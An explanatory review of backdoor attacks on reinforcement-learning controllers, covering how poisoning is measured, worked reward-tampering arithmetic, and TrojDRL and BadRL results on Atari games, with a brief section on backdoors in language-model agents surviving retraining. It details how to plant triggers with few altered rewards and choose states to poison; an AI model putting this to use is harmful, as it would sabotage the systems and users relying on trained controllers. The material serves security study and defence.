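# How few reward changes can plant a triggered behavior in a reinforcement-learning controller

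## What is a planted trigger, and how is the amount of tampering counted?

A backdoor attack on reinforcement learning tampers with a controller's training so that the finished controller behaves normally almost all the time but takes one chosen wrong action when a particular signal, the trigger, appears. The controller might steer a simulated car, play a video game or drive a small robot. Research on these attacks dates from about 2019, and much of it concerns how few training steps an attacker has to alter and how much the rewards at those steps have to change. The published results are hard to compare, partly because researchers count different things.

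### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a class of methods for sequential decisions, in which an agent (here, the controller) interacts with an external environment. At each step, the controller receives an observation of the environment's state, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. An episode is a run of steps from start to end, such as one game. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that actions with good results become more likely.

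Good results include later ones. Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, and most algorithms shrink distant rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

When γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, explains the intuition as "cash now is better than cash later" and adds that discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite.

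The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the controller can expect from that state onward under its current policy. Suppose a warehouse cart earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and 0 at every other step, and a delivery takes about 100 steps. The cart earns 0.01 per step on average, so with γ at 0.99 its value is about 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the controller first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. Suppose the cart is at a junction where Q is 1.2 for a right turn and 0.8 for a left turn, and its policy picks each half the time. The junction's value is then 1.0, and the advantage is +0.2 for the right turn and −0.2 for the left. An algorithm that learns from advantages will make the policy turn right more often.

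Most of this practice takes place in a simulator, because trial and error on real hardware is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Simulated training runs often last tens of millions of steps, so even a small percentage of tampered steps can be a large number.

### The attacker's two aims

An attacker who plants a trigger first wants to control the policy, so that it takes the target action in any triggered state, meaning a state in which the trigger is present. The attack success rate is how often it does so. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) measured this rate by recording an ordinary episode, adding the trigger to every observation in it, and calculating the probability that the policy picks the target action. The rate does not depend on the action's consequences. If the target action is a left turn, a cart that turns left into a wall when the trigger appears counts as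 a full success.

The attacker's other aim is to preserve the clean return, the total reward that the policy earns when no trigger is present. The cart's owner will test whether it delivers parcels in the simulator and won't deploy it if it delivers badly. The attacker therefore tries to minimize the difference in value between the poisoned policy and an untampered one, averaged over the states of the original environment. Rathbun and colleagues divided the poisoned controller's return by that of a controller trained without interference, so 100% means no loss.

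An attacker can easily achieve either aim alone. Doing nothing leaves the clean return unchanged, and heavily rewarding left turns everywhere produces a cart that turns left everywhere. A small tampering figure therefore means little unless the results for both aims are reported with it.

In *TrojDRL*, an early attack on controllers for Atari video games, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues added a check that an untampered policy scores about the same with the trigger as without it. Neural networks can react badly to small changes in their input even when nobody has tampered with them, and the check separates a planted response from this fragility. Their trigger was a 3-by-3 grey square in the top left corner of the game image, a region that supposedly doesn't affect play.

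### Four measures of tampering

A poisoned step is a training step at which the attacker altered the observation, the reward or the action. Such steps can be counted in very different ways. Suppose the cart trains for 10 million steps, making about 100,000 deliveries and collecting about 100,000 in reward. At 1,000 of the 10 million steps, an attacker puts a yellow square into the camera image, then adds 50 to the reward if the cart turns left and subtracts 50 if it does anything else.

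| Measure | Definition | The cart's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of poisoned steps | Steps at which the attacker altered something | 1,000 |
| Poisoning rate | Poisoned steps divided by all training steps | 0.01% |
| Reward change size | Difference between the reward the environment gave and the reward the learner received at one step | 50, where the highest honest reward is 1 |
| Total change | Reward change sizes added up over training, ignoring plus and minus signs | 50,000, half of all the honest reward |

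The attack changes the reward at only one step in 10,000, so a person who checked a random sample of a few hundred steps would probably miss it. But each change is fifty times the reward for a delivery, and about fifty times the discounted return the cart can expect from all its future deliveries. A one-line program that flagged any reward outside the range 0 to 1 would catch the attack at the first poisoned step.

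A second attacker could reach the same total of 50,000 by shifting a million rewards by 0.05 each. The poisoning rate would then be 10%, a thousand times higher, and no single change would look strange. The two attacks may not work equally well, but a reader can't tell them apart from the total alone.

The rate has its own weakness because it depends on how long the victim trains. If the cart's training is extended to 100 million steps and the attacker still makes 1,000 changes, the rate drops to 0.001% even though the attacker does just as much work. The best-known early figure, TrojDRL's 0.025%, is 20,000 poisoned steps out of 80 million.

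Real attacks, like the invented one, can be small on one measure and large on another. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, ran TrojDRL and SleeperNets on the Atari game Q\*bert, where honest rewards lie between 0 and 1. The altered rewards ranged from −5 to +6. Because reward scales differ between environments, the size of a change is meaningful only relative to the environment's normal reward range.

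Papers also use the same symbols for different quantities. Kiourti and colleagues use B for the attacker's budget, the number of steps it can poison. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use B for the largest change at any one step and C for the number of altered steps. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep that meaning of B but use C for the total change over training. A budget of C = 1,000 therefore allows 1,000 altered steps in the 2022 paper, but twenty changes of 50 each would use it up in the 2023 paper. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, cap the size of each change and set no separate limit on the number of changes.

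*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) probably has the clearest accounting of tampering, with separate formulas for the number of altered rewards, the total change in rewards and the number of altered actions. The total change can never exceed the number of altered rewards times the largest single change. In one of the paper's settings, altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, as the unaltered ones do, so no single change can exceed 1 and the total change can't exceed the number of altered rewards.

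The stated poisoning rate can understate how much an attack tampers with training. In SleeperNets, the rate is the share of observations that receive the trigger, but the attack also rewrites the reward of the step before each one, so the number of altered rewards can be up to twice what the rate suggests. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise states a rate that covers only the triggered steps, although its attack, Daze, also disrupts some of the steps that follow. On Hopper, a standard simulated robot task, the stated rate was 1% and the attack disrupted a further 0.3% of steps.

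### What the attacker can alter

Four things are open to tampering in principle, and published attacks differ in which of them they assume.

An attacker inserts the trigger into the controller's observation. Most simulated experiments let the attacker edit the observation freely, which is less realistic for physical machines. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a real robot combines several kinds of input, and that an attacker may be able to influence only some of them.

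The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. Changing it requires access to the program that computes it, to the training data in memory, or to the people whose feedback supplies it. Xu and colleagues describe an example of the last route, in which a user gives malicious feedback.

An attacker can change the action in two ways. TrojDRL's stronger version replaces the controller's choice before it takes effect, so the game character makes the substituted move. The attack in *Adversarial Inception* edits the recorded action after the episode has finished, so the learner trains on a move the character never made.

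Daze tampers with the dynamics, the rules that turn a state and an action into the next state. When the controller doesn't take the target action in a triggered state, the malicious simulator replaces its chosen actions with random ones for a while, which lowers the controller's untampered rewards.

| Attack | Observation | Reward | Action | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, weaker version (Kiourti and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | no |
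| TrojDRL, stronger version | yes | yes | yes, before it takes effect | no |
| SleeperNets (Rathbun and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Adversarial Inception (Rathbun and colleagues) | yes | yes, within the normal range | yes, in the record | no |
| Combined attack (Rangi and colleagues) | no | yes | yes, before it takes effect | no |
| Daze (Rathbun and colleagues) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attacks by Zhang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Xu and Singh | no | yes | no | no |

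"Few reward changes" means something different in the last row of this table than in the rows for TrojDRL and SleeperNets. An attacker who inserts the trigger creates situations that the environment would not produce by itself. The theory behind SleeperNets assumes that no triggered state ever occurs in clean training, although Rathbun and colleagues add that in practice such states need only be rare. In the cart's run, the yellow square appears at 1,000 steps and the attacker sets the reward at all of them, so everything the cart learns about yellow squares comes from the attacker.

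In reward-only poisoning, the attacker can't edit the camera image and has to rely on a natural trigger, something that already appears in the warehouse, such as a yellow pallet visible at 2% of steps. Over 10 million steps the cart sees the pallet 200,000 times, so 1,000 altered rewards make up only half a percent of its experience with yellow pallets. From the other 199,000 rewards, which are unaltered, it learns to drive as usual. The number of altered rewards and their share of training are the same as before, but the attacker has far less influence over what the cart learns about the trigger. A rarer pallet would narrow this gap, but it would seldom appear when the attacker wants it.

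Reward-only studies also tend to have other goals, so their numbers do not apply directly to planted triggers. Xu and colleagues try to make the whole policy perform badly, whereas a planted trigger is meant to preserve the clean return. Xu and Singh try to impose a complete target policy. Zhang and colleagues come closer to a planted trigger because they allow for an attacker who cares about the controller's behavior in only a small set of states.

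These distinctions matter because different people often write different parts of a training setup. As Rathbun and colleagues observe, common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo take in actions and return states, and the user's own code computes the reward. A dishonest simulator developer could therefore insert a trigger without being able to change any rewards, while someone who tampered with the reward code might be able to change nothing else. The reward code may come from a colleague, a stranger whose project the user downloaded, or a language model (Murphy includes a section on language models as a source of rewards). Anyone who reviews it needs some idea of how small a harmful change can be.

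## Why can so few altered rewards change what a policy does?

Reinforcement learning compares the actions available in each state. To plant a trigger, an attacker only has to change rewards in triggered states so that the target action looks better than the other actions there. If those states are rare, the altered rewards can be a tiny share of all training rewards but still make up most of the rewards the controller learns from in those states.

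### How a reward becomes a preference

Many of the attacked controllers use an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each state. After the controller acts, the algorithm estimates the action's advantage by comparing the rewards that followed with the critic's estimate. It then adjusts the policy's weights θ:

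change in θ = learning rate × A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. A positive advantage therefore raises the action's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

Suppose the warehouse cart sees the attacker's yellow square and is currently equally likely to turn left or right. Left is again the target action. This example ignores all later rewards to keep the numbers simple.

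| Reward for left | Reward for right | Value of the state | Advantage of left | Advantage of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

If both turns earn a reward of 1, the critic learns that a state with a yellow square is worth 1. Each turn is then only as good as the critic expects, so the policy learns no preference between them. Kiourti and colleagues used this effect deliberately in an untargeted version of TrojDRL, which substituted random actions in triggered states and rewarded all of them so that the policy would act almost at random when the trigger appeared.

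An attacker who also penalizes right turns doubles the advantage of a left turn without using any reward larger than 1, but must then alter the reward whichever way the cart turns. TrojDRL's targeted attack used both rewards and penalties, and it failed on the game Breakout when the researchers left the penalties out.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, compared several reward rules across 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm. Giving +1 for the target action and −1 for any other action produced an average attack success rate of 58%. A small bonus without the penalties that Cui, Han and colleagues (2024) had originally paired it with in *BadRL* produced only 30%. Adding 10 to the reward for the target action, again without penalties, produced 74%, but the average normalized clean return was 75%, compared with 91% under the first rule. The bonuses differ in size, so the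 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, but it suggests that a large bonus can replace them with some loss of normal performance.

### A worked example

Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. In its basic form it keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves the entry for the action just taken part of the way toward the observed result:

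new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the entry. Zhang and colleagues analyzed attacks on this rule, in which the attacker adds an amount to the reward before the update.

Take a triggered state in which the correct action is worth 10 and the target action 7. The learning rate is 0.1 and all other values stay fixed. Each time the controller tries the target action, the attacker adds a bonus b to the reward. The entry for the target action then closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 7 + b, so after n rewarded trials it stands at

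7 + b × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

With a bonus of 4, the entry rises to 7.4, then 7.76, then 8.08. It reaches 9.983 after 13 trials and 10.085 after 14, when the controller first ranks the target action highest.

| Bonus | Rewarded trials before the choice flips | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | never | – |
| 3.1 | 33 | 102.3 |
| 4 | 14 | 56 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 31 | 1 | 31 |

The bonus has to exceed 3, the gap between the two actions. With a bonus of exactly 3, the entry approaches 10 but never passes it, however many rewards the attacker alters. Above that threshold, the attacker can alter fewer rewards by using a larger bonus. Doubling the bonus from 4 to 8 cuts the number of altered rewards from 14 to 5 and also reduces the total change. The attacker has to make the most changes when the bonus is just above the threshold, where it takes 33 and most of them barely move the entry.

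The figure of 3 applies to an attacker who only adds to rewards in this one state. If the attacker also subtracts from the reward for the correct action, each change only has to exceed 1.5. Zhang and colleagues derived more general limits for table-based Q-learning with a gradually shrinking learning rate. With a single triggered state, no attack can keep the policy choosing the target action if every change is smaller than (1 − γ)/2 times the gap, and some attack always can if changes may exceed (1 + γ)/2 times the gap. For a gap of 3 and γ = 0.9, those limits are 0.15 and 2.85. The lower limit is small because it also covers attackers who alter rewards everywhere, and small changes to many later rewards add up in the value of an earlier action.

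### Rare states and rarely tried actions

The attacker can reward the target action only when the controller takes it. If the controller takes it on 5% of its visits to the triggered state, rewarding it 14 times requires about 280 visits. If that state occurs on 0.01% of all steps, 280 visits require about 2.8 million steps. A rare state or action therefore lengthens the training that the attack needs far more than it raises the number of altered rewards, which is still 14 in this example.

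The poisoning rate in this example is 14 in 2.8 million steps, or 0.0005%. With a bonus of 8, it is 5 in 1 million, also 0.0005%. Until the choice flips, the rate depends only on how rare the state and the action are. If the state made up 1% of steps, the same 14 bonuses would be 0.05% of a 28,000-step run. A very low poisoning rate can therefore result from a rare trigger or a long training run, so it is weak evidence that the attack itself is efficient.

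Theory supports the link between rarity and training length. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning estimates every entry to within an error ε after a number of steps that is at most of the order of

1 / (μ(1 − γ)⁵ε²) + t / (μ(1 − γ))

apart from logarithmic factors. Here μ is the long-run frequency of the rarest pair of state and action, and t measures how long the sequence of states takes to settle into its long-run pattern. Both terms double when μ halves. In the worked example that pair occurs at most 5 times in a million steps. The theorem concerns honest rewards and accurate values throughout the table, so it supports the direction of the argument and can't confirm the figure of 2.8 million.

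When an action is never tried, μ is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out that untried actions are common, because a policy may rule out actions that clearly perform badly. A harmful target action is likely to be one of them. Some attackers therefore force the action. *TooBadRL* (2025) describes an attack that periodically replaces the controller's choice with the target action, so that the controller experiences that action in triggered states.

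Forcing the controller to take the target action matters most when actions are continuous, such as the exact torque on a joint, because a controller seldom hits a particular value by chance. When Ma and colleagues removed forcing from their attack, its success rate fell from 89% to 42% on simulated robot tasks and from 53% to 10% on tasks with several agents. On six classic control tasks, most of which offer only a few possible actions, the success rate barely changed, from 86% to 84%. Cui and colleagues also reported lower success on Atari games when they could not force actions. But Rathbun and colleagues reached 100% with SleeperNets on six tasks without changing the controller's actions. All six had discrete actions, so ordinary exploration presumably tried the target action often enough.

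Penalties also take effect in fewer visits than bonuses here, which follows from the arithmetic, although these experiments don't isolate the effect. The controller in the example takes the correct action on 95% of visits. An attacker who subtracts 4 from that action's reward each time needs 14 changes to push its estimated value below 7. Bonuses take as many changes, but the attacker can make the 14 penalty changes within about 15 visits instead of 280. With more than two actions, the attacker has to push down every action that ranks above the target.

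An attacker who can insert the trigger controls how often triggered states occur, and only has to wait for the policy to take the action. If the trigger occurs naturally, the attacker has to wait for the trigger as well.

### What happens when the bonus stops

After 14 bonuses of 4, the entry for the target action is 10.085. If the attacker then stops, the controller receives the unaltered reward of 7 the next time it takes the target action, and the entry drops to 0.9 × 10.085 + 0.1 × 7, or about 9.78. The correct action, at 10, has the highest entry again, so a single unaltered trial has undone the attack. The preference took 280 visits to plant, but it will probably disappear on the next visit, because the controller now prefers the target action and, if it explores as before, takes it on about 95% of visits.

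If the attacker keeps adding the bonus, the preference lasts longer once the bonus stops. With a bonus of 4, the entry eventually approaches 11, and the preference then survives two unaltered trials before disappearing on the third. With a bonus of 8, the entry approaches 15 and the preference survives nine. But maintaining the preference takes more altered rewards than planting it, because the controller now takes the target action 19 times as often and the attacker has to add the bonus each time.

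A preference planted with penalties fades more slowly. After 14 penalties of 4, the correct action's estimated value is 6.92, and one trial with an unaltered reward would raise it back above 7. But the controller now tries that action on only 5% of visits, so it takes about 20 visits on average for that trial to happen.

A table entry changes only when the controller visits that state and takes that action. If triggered states occur only when the attacker inserts the trigger, later training without it leaves their entries unchanged, so the preference lasts indefinitely. A natural trigger keeps appearing with unaltered rewards, so the preference starts to fade as soon as the attacker stops. The tabular case therefore suggests that an attacker can tamper briefly if the trigger is inserted but must keep tampering if it is natural.

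### Where neural networks depart from the table

Most of the attacked controllers use neural networks, for which there is much less theory. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) deal mainly with tabular reinforcement learning and note that sharp, complete results exist only for relatively basic settings. The effects of altered rewards on networks therefore have to be learned mostly from experiments.

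The biggest difference between a table and a network is that a network uses the same weights for all its inputs, which helps the attacker. In a table, every triggered state has its own entries, so the attacker would need 14 bonuses for each one. A network can learn one rule, such as "if there is a grey square in the corner, move right", and apply it to screens it has never seen. An Atari game can show far more different screens than any training run will visit, and TrojDRL altered only 20,000 steps, so the high success rates are hard to explain without this kind of generalization.

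The rule is easiest to learn when the trigger is unlike anything else in training. Rathbun and colleagues used distinctive triggers. In a simulated driving task, the car's distance sensors showed four obstacles around it, though the environment had only one. In a bitcoin-trading task, the trigger was an extra input that was 1 in triggered states and 0 otherwise. A network can separate such states from normal ones almost perfectly, which limits the conflict between altered and unaltered rewards.

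Ma and colleagues argue that the planted task is also simpler than the main one because the controller only has to learn a single response, whatever else is going on. They expected the planted task to dominate early training, so they delayed their attack. The planted task may well be simpler, but their own test gives little support to the prediction that it would dominate, since removing the delay did not lower the clean return in any of the three groups of tasks.

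Because a network shares weights across states, altered rewards in triggered states may also change what it does in ordinary ones. Ma and colleagues found that the clean return tends to fall as the planted reward grows. An attacker has no reason to avoid huge bonuses in a table with all other values fixed, but in a network each increase risks lowering the clean return.

An attacker can, at least roughly, make up for altering fewer rewards by making each change larger. On a simulated highway-merging task, Rathbun and colleagues tested TrojDRL's fixed bonus and penalty with 0.5% of steps poisoned. Raising the fixed reward from 30 to 40 lifted the success rate from 17% to 57%. Keeping it at 40 and poisoning 2.5% of steps took the rate above 90%, though the clean return dropped by 11%. They averaged each result over only three training runs, which varied widely. Altering more rewards also stops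 helping at some point. On the classic control tasks, Ma and colleagues saw only minor fluctuations when they poisoned one step in 64 instead of one in 16.

A single bonus of 31 flips the choice in the table, but one enormous reward is unlikely to plant a reliable response in a policy trained with PPO, the actor-critic algorithm in many of these experiments, because PPO limits how much the policy can gain from a large change in one update. None of these studies tested this.

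A trigger seems harder to plant in a controller that has already been trained. On the six classic control tasks, Ma and colleagues' attack succeeded 87% of the time on average when it began with an untrained policy and 75% when it began with a trained one. They attribute the difference to a loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes harder to change as training goes on. It may also be partly because a trained policy seldom tries actions it has learned to avoid. About three quarters of the drop came from one task, Bipedal Walker, in which the controller sets several motors on a continuous scale.

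A network can also forget its response to a trigger that no longer appears in training, because every update on ordinary states changes shared weights. This can't happen in a table, where clean training doesn't affect states that never occur. Cui and colleagues give the risk of forgetting as a reason for tuning their trigger, and TrojDRL's attack on Breakout failed when all the poisoned steps came early in training.

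In other experiments, the link lasted longer. *BACKDOORL* (2021) describes an attack on controllers for two-player games that uses an opponent's moves as the trigger. Retraining did not fully remove the planted behavior, and another 500 rounds changed the win rate by no more than about one percentage point. *BACKDOORL* conjectures that the trigger seldom appears in normal play, so the controller gets little chance to unlearn its response. Ma and colleagues later gave poisoned controllers another 1 million clean training steps on one task and 5 million on another. The attack's success rate fell gradually but did not reach zero.

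SleeperNets provides indirect evidence of the same kind. Rathbun and colleagues resumed poisoning only when the attack's measured success rate fell below 100%. On the bitcoin-trading task, they had allowed for poisoning 0.005% of steps but poisoned only 0.0006%, so the link must have survived long stretches of clean training with only occasional further poisoning. How long it survives seems to depend on the trigger, the task and when poisoning stops, and no one has a formula for it comparable to the one for the table.

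Research on other kinds of neural network suggests that forgetting is often incomplete. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that further training of a language-model agent sometimes erased the link between trigger and action and sometimes preserved or weakened it. In some cases the model still detected the trigger but responded with a different action. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small number of poisoned examples revived a planted response after a defender had removed it. These studies did not test controllers, but if controllers behave the same way, an attacker could restore a faded response with fewer altered rewards than it took to plant it.

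## How few poisoned steps were enough in the Atari experiments?

Later researchers usually try to beat the figures from two attacks on Atari video games. TrojDRL, published in 2020, planted a trigger by poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025%. In 2024, BadRL lowered the rate to between 0.002% and 0.003%. Most of that reduction seems to come from a better trigger. More tampering did not always help, and in both studies the heaviest poisoning ruined the controller's normal play.

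Atari games are popular for this research because they are simple and take little compute to run. The observation is the screen, the reward comes from the score, and the controller chooses among a few joystick moves.

### TrojDRL's 20,000 steps

Kiourti and colleagues attacked a parallel version of the advantage actor-critic algorithm on five games: Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Crazy Climber. Their attacker could change the observations, actions and rewards that pass between the controller and the game, but not the algorithm or the networks. Once every 4,000 steps, the attack put the 3-by-3 grey square into the image and replaced the reward with +1 or −1, the ends of the normalized reward range.

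The strong attacker, such as a cloud service that the victim pays to do the training, also overrides the controller's choice of action. It alternates between the target action, which earns +1, and some other action, which earns −1, so 20,000 poisoned steps contain 10,000 examples of each. The weak attacker tampers only with the game. It lets the controller choose an action in the triggered state, then rewards the target action and penalizes any other. A Breakout controller has four actions and presumably picks them roughly at random at first, so about three quarters of the weak attacker's early changes would be penalties. Once the trigger works, nearly all of them would be bonuses.

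In all five games, the controllers trained with 20,000 poisoned steps took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present.

The untargeted version, which makes the controller act almost at random, needed 80,000 to 320,000 poisoned steps depending on the game, or 0.1% to 0.4% of training. Kiourti and colleagues don't explain why it needed more. One likely reason is that the attack spreads its rewards over every action. In their 2019 preprint, 80,000 poisoned steps on Crazy Climber gave each of the game's nine actions only about 8,900 rewards.

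A controller that takes the target action doesn't necessarily play badly, so the researchers also measured time to failure. They started from a random point in a game, showed the trigger at every step from then on, and counted the steps until the controller lost a life. They showed the trigger to the untampered controller too. The table gives the averages, with the points scored in that time in brackets.

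| Game | Strong attacker | Weak attacker | Untargeted attack | Untampered controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 (1) | 27 (1) | 32 (2) | 822 (250) |
| Q\*bert | 34 (70) | 35 (658) | 68 (965) | 570 (7,890) |
| Seaquest | 33 (10) | 40 (7) | 124 (32) | 274 (220) |
| Space Invaders | 75 (2) | 140 (13) | 102 (50) | 221 (161) |
| Crazy Climber | 423 (0) | 483 (0) | 446 (0) | 664 (13,870) |

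In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and the ball hits the paddle about every 20 steps. A controller that lasts 24 steps has therefore missed about the first ball that came down. In Crazy Climber, time to failure is a poor measure of the damage, because the poisoned controllers survived almost as long as the untampered one and the differences are smaller than the standard deviations of 384 to 480 steps. But the poisoned controllers scored nothing, so they had presumably stopped climbing.

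The strong attacker had little advantage at this budget. On Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, its controllers failed at most seven steps sooner than the weak attacker's. The averages differed more on Space Invaders (75 steps against 140), but both had standard deviations of more than 90. Someone who can tamper only with the game could therefore do about as much harm as someone who runs the whole training process.

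The poisoning did not seem to harm normal play. In the preprint, the poisoned Breakout controllers lasted 621 to 741 steps on average when no trigger appeared, compared with 613 for an untampered one. The standard deviations were all several hundred steps.

Kiourti and colleagues showed only that 20,000 poisoned steps were enough and left further reductions to future work, though the figure is often quoted as a minimum. It is also specific to their trigger, since they noted in the preprint that smaller patterns needed more poisoning.

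*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a US government research program on planted triggers. According to the report, the program's evaluation team began building its own poisoned controllers after TrojDRL appeared. The team had some early successes, then mixed results when it moved to settings with several controllers.

### The same attack's failures on Breakout

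Kiourti and colleagues also reported failures, all on Breakout, which are as informative about the number of poisoned steps needed as the successes are.

| Poisoning on Breakout | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 20,000 steps, evenly spaced, with rewards of +1 and −1 | Attack succeeds |
| The first 20,000 steps of training | Attack fails |
| 20,000 steps in the middle of training | Attack fails |
| The last 20,000 steps of training | Attack fails |
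| 1 million steps | Controller fails to learn the game |
| Rewards of +1 only, without the penalties | Attack fails |

The three bunched attacks failed even though they used the same number of poisoned steps as the successful one. Forgetting can't explain all three failures, because poisoning the last 20,000 steps also failed, and no clean training came afterward. It could explain why the earliest attack failed, since almost 80 million clean steps followed it, and perhaps why the middle one did.

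The bunching itself must have mattered there. One possible reason is that every screen in the burst carries the grey square, so the network never trains on triggered and ordinary screens together. Another is that 20,000 consecutive steps affect relatively few updates of the network, while steps spaced 4,000 apart affect many. A controller near the end of training may also be harder to change, as Ma and colleagues found when they attacked controllers that had already learned their tasks. Kiourti and colleagues didn't test these explanations against each other, and they don't say how many training runs they did for each result.

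The attack on 1 million steps put rewards unrelated to Breakout on 1.25% of training steps, fifty times the successful amount. An untrained agent seldom hits a brick, so real rewards are scarce early in training and the false ones may have obscured them. Breakout therefore has an upper limit on poisoning as well as a lower one. The upper limit lies between 20,000 and 1 million steps, and Kiourti and colleagues report no results between those amounts for the targeted attack.

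The failure with positive rewards alone fits the earlier example of the cart, in which both turns earn +1 and neither gains an advantage.

TrojDRL set its poisoning schedule before training began. Kiourti and colleagues suggested a version that would monitor the controller and decide when to tamper, but warned that the monitoring could be resource-intensive. Rathbun and colleagues later did roughly this in SleeperNets, pausing the poisoning whenever the trigger already worked every time. A fixed schedule has to keep poisoning in case the triggered behavior fades, so it probably poisons many steps that an adaptive attack could skip.

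### BadRL and the choice of states

TrojDRL poisoned whatever screen happened to come up at the appointed step. Cui and colleagues argued that many of those steps are wasted, because a wrong action often costs the controller very little. They ranked states by what they call the attack value:

attack value of s = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, target action)

Q\* is the expected return when the controller takes the given action and plays optimally from then on. In the worked example above, the correct action is worth 10 and the target action 7, so the attack value is 3.

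The paper illustrates this with Breakout, where the target action is to stay still and the attacker considers moments when the best action is to move right. If the ball is still far away, the paddle can miss a step and catch up, so the attack value is close to zero, but if the ball is about to land just to the right of the paddle, standing still loses a life.

The attacker can't know Q\* exactly, so Cui and colleagues assume that it can practice without limit in a simulator of the game, which gives it estimates of Q\* and a policy of its own. During the victim's training, the attacker considers only states in which this policy would choose a particular action, such as moving right. It keeps a list of their attack values and poisons a state only if its value ranks in the top k percent of those seen so far, stopping when it reaches its budget. At the poisoned steps, it forces actions and alternates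 bonuses and penalties, much like TrojDRL's strong attacker, but each bonus equals the smallest positive reward in the game.

Cui and colleagues also proved that a policy exists that takes the target action in all the chosen states when the trigger is present and plays optimally otherwise. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur in the clean game and that each chosen state has a single best action. It constructs an altered game in which the best action and the target action swap roles. This shows that the two aims are compatible, but it doesn't give the number of poisoned steps needed to achieve them.

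The numbers come from experiments on four games. Cui and colleagues ran TrojDRL at the same poisoning rates for comparison, and averaged every result over five training runs with 30 test games each. Clean return is given relative to that of a normally trained controller.

| Game | Poisoning rate | BadRL success | TrojDRL success | BadRL clean return | TrojDRL clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
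| Pong | 0.003% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% | 26.8% | 100% | 94.9% |
| Q\*bert | 0.002% | 100% | 35.3% | 93.9% | 78.0% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% | 15.9% | 99.2% | 95.5% |

Cui and colleagues describe their poisoning rate as a tenth of TrojDRL's 0.025%, but it is closer to an eighth for Pong and Breakout and about a twelfth for the other two games.

On Pong, TrojDRL's evenly spaced steps and plain trigger reached 99.4% attack success with 0.003% of steps poisoned. That left almost no room for improvement and shows that, on at least one game, the older attack needed far less poisoning than its published rate. TrojDRL's results on Q\*bert varied widely. Their standard deviation is 37 percentage points, larger than the average, so the attack may have worked quite well in some runs and hardly at all in others. Both attacks use fixed rewards, and Rathbun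 and colleagues later found that such attacks often fail at one of the attacker's two aims on other tasks.

The rates are hard to convert into steps, because Cui and colleagues don't give the total number of training steps. If they trained for 80 million steps, as Kiourti and colleagues did, 0.003% is 2,400 poisoned steps and 0.002% is 1,600. If they trained for 10 million, those rates are 300 and 200 steps.

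Their training curve for Breakout is also confusing. They report a success rate of 76% after 10,000 "training steps" and 100% after 30,000. But at a rate of 0.003%, the attack can poison only about one step in 33,000, so it would have altered a single step by the time it reached 100%. One altered step is very unlikely to have produced that result, so the curve probably counts something larger than a step of the game, perhaps network updates that each draw on many steps.

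On the same curve, TrojDRL's success rate on Breakout rose from 15% to 42% and then fell to 21%, without settling. An agent that learned the triggered response after a poisoned step and lost it before the next one would produce a pattern like this, although the results vary enough between runs to obscure it.

The two success rates also come from different tests. Cui and colleagues showed BadRL's trigger only in states with high attack values. They showed TrojDRL's trigger in consecutive states, until they had used it twice as often as BadRL's or the game was lost. BadRL's controller had to respond correctly in one kind of situation, such as a ball about to land on the right, while TrojDRL's had to do so on whatever screen came next. BadRL's task is probably easier to learn from a few examples. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, because nobody has tested BadRL's controllers on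 ordinary screens.

### What made the lower rate possible

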